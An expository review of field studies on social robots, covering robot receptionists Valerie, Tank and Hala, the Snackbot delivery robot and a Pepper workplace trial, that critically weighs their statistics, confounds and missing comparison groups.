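Visitors to Hala, the robot receptionist in Doha, asked more personal questions than Tank's visitors did. *Dialogue Patterns of an Arabic Robot Receptionist* (Makatchev, Fanaswala and colleagues, 2010) compared the two robots using only Hala's English conversations. Simmons and colleagues later reported the main figures.

| | Hala | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 120 seconds | 63 seconds |
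| Opened with a greeting | 38.7% | 39.4% |
| Asked personal questions | 57% | 31% |
| Answers that received thanks | 2.3% | 12.9% |

People routinely asked Hala about her relationship status and proposed marriage to her. Culture may explain the figures, but the robots also differed in gender, personality and knowledge, and different people worked in their buildings. Simmons and colleagues list all of these as possible explanations. Hala's position beside human receptionists could matter most, because anyone in a hurry could ask a person, which would leave the robot with the people who wanted to play. This could also explain the lack of thanks, since people are less likely to thank a robot for telling them whether it is married than for helping them find a room.

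### Did people lose interest?

The published daily rates appear to show a steep decline.

| Period | Robot | Interactions a day | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months | Valerie | 88 | median just under 30 seconds |
| March and April 2008 | Tank | 43 | average 55 seconds |
| January 2009 to June 2011 | Tank | 27.5 | average 9.5 turns |

The rows aren't directly comparable, although use fell by more than two thirds across them. The first row is for a different robot, in months when newspapers and radio were covering it. The second covers only weeks in term time, and the third covers two and a half years, including summers.

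The counts also depend on how researchers divide the logs into visits. Lee and colleagues defined an interaction as starting when the laser detected someone approaching and ending when it detected them leaving. If the laser lost a person halfway through, one visit could become two, and a group taking turns at the keyboard could count once or several times. The laser was unreliable. In the two days of video, the robot registered 772 people as interacting, while human observers counted 195. Usage counts should be much more accurate because they require someone to have typed, but totals for the same robot can still differ considerably.

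The decline looks smaller when measured in turns instead of visits. Makatchev and colleagues' dialogues from spring 2008 averaged 6.6 turns, including the robot's. At about 39 dialogues per weekday, that makes roughly 260 turns a day, about the same as in the later period, which had 27.5 longer interactions a day. The 2008 total excludes dialogues of more than 20 turns, so people probably did talk to Tank less as the years went by, but the fall was likely smaller than the drop from 43 to 27.5 suggests.

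Simmons and colleagues present the figure of 27.5 as what remained after the novelty wore off. The size of the novelty effect can't be determined without a count from Tank's first months that uses the same definition. Simmons originally worried that people would ignore the robot after a week or two, but they were still typing to Tank more than five years after it started work.

### Was it the character?

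Simmons and colleagues conclude that their design approach, which includes backstories, expressions and social behaviour, produces robots that can hold a community's interest for many years. They say that many people visited to follow the stories and that some became quite emotionally attached. Simmons told National Public Radio that when Valerie left after two years, people most often asked "Where's Valerie?", and the next most common remark was "Bring her back." He expected people to become even more attached to Tank.

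These anecdotes are believable, and some visitors probably did enjoy the stories. But the group never ran a version of the robot without a character, so it can't say how many people would have come anyway. Newcomers regularly pass through a university lobby, including a new class of students every autumn, and a talking head that gave directions might have drawn a few dozen of them a day without a life story. People might also have missed any familiar machine that disappeared after two years.

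Visitors' questions about the robot are weaker evidence of interest in its soap opera than they seem. In 2005, National Public Radio reported that about 20% of questions concerned Tank's life and took this as a sign that the soap opera was working. The 2008 figure is higher, at 31.0%, but it is a share of interactions, not questions. The category also includes questions such as the robot's name and age, which people ask of almost anything that talks. In Lee and colleagues' data, 31% of greeters and 20% of the others asked for such basic facts. Questions about family, friends and pets, the subjects of most of the running stories, came up in 15% of conversations with greeters and 18% of the others. Those shares are sizable, but they don't show whether people were returning to follow the story or asking for the first time.

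A laboratory study could hardly have settled the matter either, since its participants can't wander off after 12 seconds or come back months later. Sabanovic and colleagues give another reason for the group's practice of studying robots in public. They argue that roboticists who test a robot in their own laboratory unknowingly help it, by guiding participants and by judging the robot on the assumptions they built into it. They want trained social scientists to observe robots among people who haven't been guided. Simmons and colleagues also point out that a public robot may meet far more people than a robot in a controlled experiment.

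These are good reasons for putting the robot in a lobby, but they don't explain the missing comparison, since the group varied other things about the robots there, such as Valerie's mood. A fair test of the character would have been more expensive, though. The group would have needed a second robot in a similar building that had the same face and gave the same directions but had no life story, and a way of recognising who came back. Switching the stories off for a few weeks would not have been enough, because regular visitors would have remembered them.

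## Can a robot in the building change how people behave?

Simmons's group ran several experiments in the lobby, changing something about the robot and checking the logs for a difference. In one, Valerie looked happy, neutral or sad for a whole day at a time over nine weeks. Earlier research had shown only that people could recognise a robot's passing emotions, and Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2006), in *Interactions with a Moody Robot*, wanted to know how people would react to a lasting mood.

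Valerie's moods looked fairly similar. On sad days she looked away from visitors or seemed to sigh. On neutral days she either smiled and nodded once or glanced away briefly. On happy days she smiled more widely as she nodded, or bounced her head from side to side. Visitors could still tell the moods apart and found the happy robot easier to understand and more natural, according to the Georgia Tech slides, which summarise 120 surveys from the experiment.

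The effect on conversations was less straightforward. Simmons and colleagues report the average number of turns per visitor separately for weeks with few visitors and weeks with many.

| | Happy | Neutral | Sad | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks | 3.49 | 4.19 | 3.74 | 0.03 |
| Busy weeks | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.79 | 0.05 |

People talked longest to the neutral robot in quiet weeks and least to it in busy ones. Happy and sad days did not differ significantly in either kind of week, so the effect seemed to depend on whether the robot showed a mood at all.

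Simmons and colleagues suggest that busy weeks bring more first-time visitors, who find a moody robot more interesting and stay longer. In quiet weeks, a larger share of visitors are regulars, who may feel they have more common ground with a moody robot and so need fewer conversational turns. Common ground is the shared understanding that people can take for granted when they talk.

This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. Under this explanation, a long conversation is a sign of interest in one case and a short one is a sign of understanding in the other, so almost any result would fit. Some of Valerie's visitors swiped identity cards, which the group could have used to compare newcomers with regulars directly.

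The differences are also small, at roughly half a turn per conversation, and they cancel out when quiet and busy weeks are combined. Assuming each mood had the same share of conversations in quiet and busy weeks, the nine-week averages are about 3.7 turns for happy and neutral days and 3.8 for sad ones. The finding therefore depends on splitting the weeks by traffic, and it would be much weaker evidence if the researchers chose that split after seeing the results.

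The p-values are probably too low as well. The statistics imply more than 2,650 separate conversations (the Georgia Tech slides give "over 1,600"), but the mood changed only once a day over nine working weeks, or about 45 days. A campus tour or a deadline would have affected all of that day's conversations. The group also matched the mood to Valerie's storyline, which kept the character consistent, but visitors on a sad day may have been responding to her bad news rather than her face. The slides conclude that the effect of mood is "hard to pinpoint even in a very large study".

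A robot's mood can have a clearer effect on people who have to stay with it. In *Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator* (2024), De Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues had 110 people work in small groups on a creative task, led by a robot with a positive, neutral or negative manner. The robot's mood spread to the groups, and the researchers link this to better collaboration, satisfaction and performance. The Valerie experiment counted turns, which could easily miss such an effect, because a visitor cheered up by the receptionist might not type more than usual.

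### Getting visitors to say thank you

People who greeted Tank also got more of their questions answered. The group tried to make visitors more polite, to see whether a robot could encourage good manners and whether that would help people get what they came for.

In one trial, Simmons and colleagues had Tank add "Thanks for stopping by" to its usual reply when a visitor said hello. They expected that hearing thanks would prime visitors to give it. They report that the phrase made visitors more likely to thank the robot (p = 0.03) and to say goodbye (p < 0.01). The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 1.06 to 3.15 for thanks and 1.16 to 1.64 for goodbyes, where 1 would mean no difference.

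Suppose 25% of greeters would normally thank the robot and 20% would say goodbye, roughly the rates in the 2008 logs. The phrase "thanks for stopping by" would then raise thanks to between 26% and 51%, and goodbyes to between 22% and 29%. So the phrase probably works, but its effect on thanks could be anything from negligible to very large. It may also have changed people's words more than their attitude to the robot. People tend to repeat what they have just heard, and hosts say this phrase at the end of a visit, so it could prompt a goodbye.

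The group also tested whether visitors would be more grateful if the robot seemed to be making an effort. Before answering a question about directions or the weather, Tank randomly either paused for half a second or said something like "I'll look that up". Among visitors who greeted Tank, those who encountered more pauses were more likely to thank it and say goodbye (95% interval for the odds ratio 1.19 to 3.08). The spoken phrases had no such effect, perhaps because they became annoying when repeated. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the difference, because longer conversations give visitors more chances to say thanks but contain more of both the pauses and the phrases.

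There was weaker evidence (p between 0.05 and 0.1) that the phrase led to more thanks when the robot then failed to understand, and that the pause did better before a proper answer. People may well forgive a failure more readily if the robot seems to have tried. But with several combinations of behaviour and outcome, a few results like these would turn up by chance.

Makatchev and colleagues found that 52% of visitors who began typing soon after a greeting from Tank had a question answered, compared with 42% of the others. The greeting may not have caused the difference, because Tank didn't greet people at random. In 2008 it greeted people who came close to the booth while moving forward, many of whom were probably already heading for the keyboard, perhaps with a question ready. The later software made such comparisons even less reliable, because it was designed to greet people who were likely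 to stop.

Visitors whom Tank greeted first were also less likely to say goodbye (12% versus 18%), which surprised Makatchev and colleagues. These visitors were no more likely to say thank you. Simmons and colleagues later cited the answered questions in support of greeting people first, but did not mention the less frequent goodbyes.

None of these trials showed that making visitors more sociable gets them better results, as Simmons and colleagues acknowledge. Polite visitors may get more answers simply because they take more care over what they type. A direct test would compare the share of questions answered with and without "Thanks for stopping by", but Simmons and colleagues don't report one.

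Sociability can also slow people down. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) describes an experiment in which 58 people worked on a task with a robot. Small talk built rapport but made the task take longer. In the lobby, a longer chat would keep the next visitor waiting.

### Snackbot and the ripple effects

The evidence that a robot can change how colleagues treat each other comes from a different Carnegie Mellon robot, Snackbot, which delivered snacks to offices. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues reported it in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (2012), using "ripple effect" to mean a change in behaviour that spreads beyond the original exchange between one person and the robot. Simmons was not one of the paper's four authors, but three of them, Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, also wrote the study of how people greeted Tank.

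Snackbot was four and a half feet tall and had wheels, a tray and a mouth made of lights that could smile or frown. It could find its own way along the corridors, but a hidden operator chose its lines from prepared scripts and steered when necessary, a setup researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues write in *The Snackbot* (2009) that encouraging social behaviour was one of their three original design goals, but they had not planned for the effects between colleagues, which surprised them.

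The study ran from February to June 2011 on one floor of a computer science building. Its 21 participants were eleven graduate students, eight staff, a postdoctoral researcher and a faculty member. They ordered fruit or sweets on a website, and the robot delivered the snacks on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. Each participant could use the service for two months, and the snacks were free in return for taking part.

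At the office door, Snackbot addressed people by name and made small talk about the weather or baseball for about a minute. With half of the participants, it also brought up earlier visits, for example by apologising for how often it had broken down in front of them. The researchers recorded the visits and interviewed everyone at the end.

Participants said the initial excitement wore off after two or three visits, but the social effects continued to develop. People learned manners by overhearing each other. One participant used to take her snack before the robot had finished speaking, and told it "Snackbot, go away." After hearing a colleague wish the robot a good day, she decided to be nicer, and the recordings show that she became more polite.

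Colleagues also defended Snackbot. When it asked a participant which room to show on a tour, the participant replied that someone would probably program that. An officemate said the reply had made Snackbot feel bad, and the participant apologised to the robot on the next visit. The participant knew that Snackbot had no feelings, but was polite to it partly because colleagues were present. The participant told the interviewer that the relationship was also about "other people who are around".

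In a corridor with five participants' offices, people decided that Snackbot had a crush on one participant because it visited her first and seemed to talk to her longest. Recordings show that it spoke to her about as much as to anyone else. She was "a little jealous" when the robot complimented another woman on always being in her office.

By contrast, in Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier's *"Who Ignores You Matters"* (2026), people took exclusion by a human personally but blamed exclusion by a robot on a mechanical or programming problem. The crush may have been partly a running joke. If so, it was still something new between the colleagues, but it doesn't show they believed the robot had favourites.

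A few people who shared a lab began impersonating whichever colleague was out when Snackbot came by, and one tried an Australian accent. In one corridor, people called delivery days "Snackbot days" and gathered to talk when the robot arrived. A participant there said people usually kept to themselves and might close their doors.

Five of the 21 participants found the robot's sociability pointless. One described the robot as "an ATM that dispenses snacks", and another pointed out that hotel guests don't start chatting with room service. All 21, including those who liked the conversations, thought the robot should notice when they were busy.

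Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and some of the most striking behaviour occurred in only one corridor or lab. Lee and colleagues compared each participant's first four visits with later ones. The average share of participants who called the robot a friend, or referred to it and themselves as "us", rose from 13% to 25% (p = .03). They also report that people took snacks early less often and smiled more over time, but the printed averages show the opposite for both. The averages may be misprints, but neither claim is safe to use.

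The study also had no comparison group, such as a similar floor with an ordinary snack trolley. Free food at a fixed time would probably bring people into a corridor anyway, so "Snackbot days" are weak evidence for the effects of a social robot, although free food can't easily explain why someone apologised to the robot. A robot may not need to be sociable to change how people behave. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022) looks at how factory employees interact around robots that work beside them, and argues that designers should allow for wider social changes in factories too.

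### From the corridor to the lobby

Lee and colleagues note that Snackbot, unlike the receptionist in the lobby, made deliveries, moved around, took part in spoken conversations and approached people. Most of the 21 participants had used the lobby robot once or twice when it was new, which suggests that it had not become part of their working week as Snackbot did.

Learning by watching could also apply to Valerie and Tank, because visitors often came in groups and could see what worked for each other. An audience might also have affected how people treated the robot. A visitor might hold back an insult in front of a colleague but type one to amuse a friend. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

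Jealousy and a sense that the robot belongs to the team are less likely to carry over to Tank. Both depended on a robot that sought out the same few people by name and talked about their earlier visits. Tank could do little of this because few visitors swiped a card.

Snackbot's operator made sure that each person got the right script, a task that is hard to automate. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) describes a coffee robot that remembered earlier conversations and took 148 orders over 12 days in a university building. It had to identify who was present, match each person to their past conversations, and detect where one visit ended and the next began. Tank's laser also had trouble separating one visit from the next.

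### Later evidence from workplaces

Other research supports the idea that robots can improve or worsen relations between people. Connellan, in *Robotic feelings?*, describes an experiment in which teammates had better conversations with each other when their robot expressed vulnerability. Dolan (2025), in *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships*, describes another in which a robot's feedback on a shared task changed how close the participants felt to one another. The effect varied with the robot's appearance and how it communicated.

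But DBusiness' *U-M Study* reports research from Michigan and South Korea in which workers who bonded closely with robots could grow apart from their human colleagues, and teams could split into competing subgroups. A participant in *OfficeMate* (2025), a pilot study of an office assistant robot, similarly feared that staff would talk to each other less. Snackbot may have avoided these problems because it visited everyone on the corridor and gave them something to talk about together. Tank was also shared, so any effect it had on colleagues was probably more like Snackbot's.

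Ossadnik and Muehlfeld's study of a workplace robot, *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025), had the kind of comparison group that the Snackbot study lacked. An organisation that runs university canteens placed Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, at the largest of its three sites for six weeks. Pepper greeted staff at the time clock and asked how they had slept. It told jokes and mimed guitar solos in the break room, and helped customers at lunchtime.

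Afterwards, 31 employees ranked photographs of ten robots, including Pepper and Snackbot. The 14 who had interacted with Pepper gave it an average rank of 8.3 out of 10 for overall impression, compared with 6.6 among the 17 who had not (p = .028). When they ranked the robots by how much they would like to have them at work, the averages were 7.6 and 6.3 (p = .054, just short of the usual threshold for significance).

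These results suggest that contact made people like the robot more, but they don't show that it changed how colleagues treated each other. Employees chose whether to take part, and nobody ranked the robots before Pepper arrived, so the staff at the main site may already have liked robots more.

In interviews, several employees described Pepper as fun, polite or cute, and one found that chatting with it for a few minutes relieved stress on hectic days. Another lost interest quickly, and a third thought it was "like an attraction" but couldn't see it as an assistant. Several months after the trial, management decided not to buy a Pepper.
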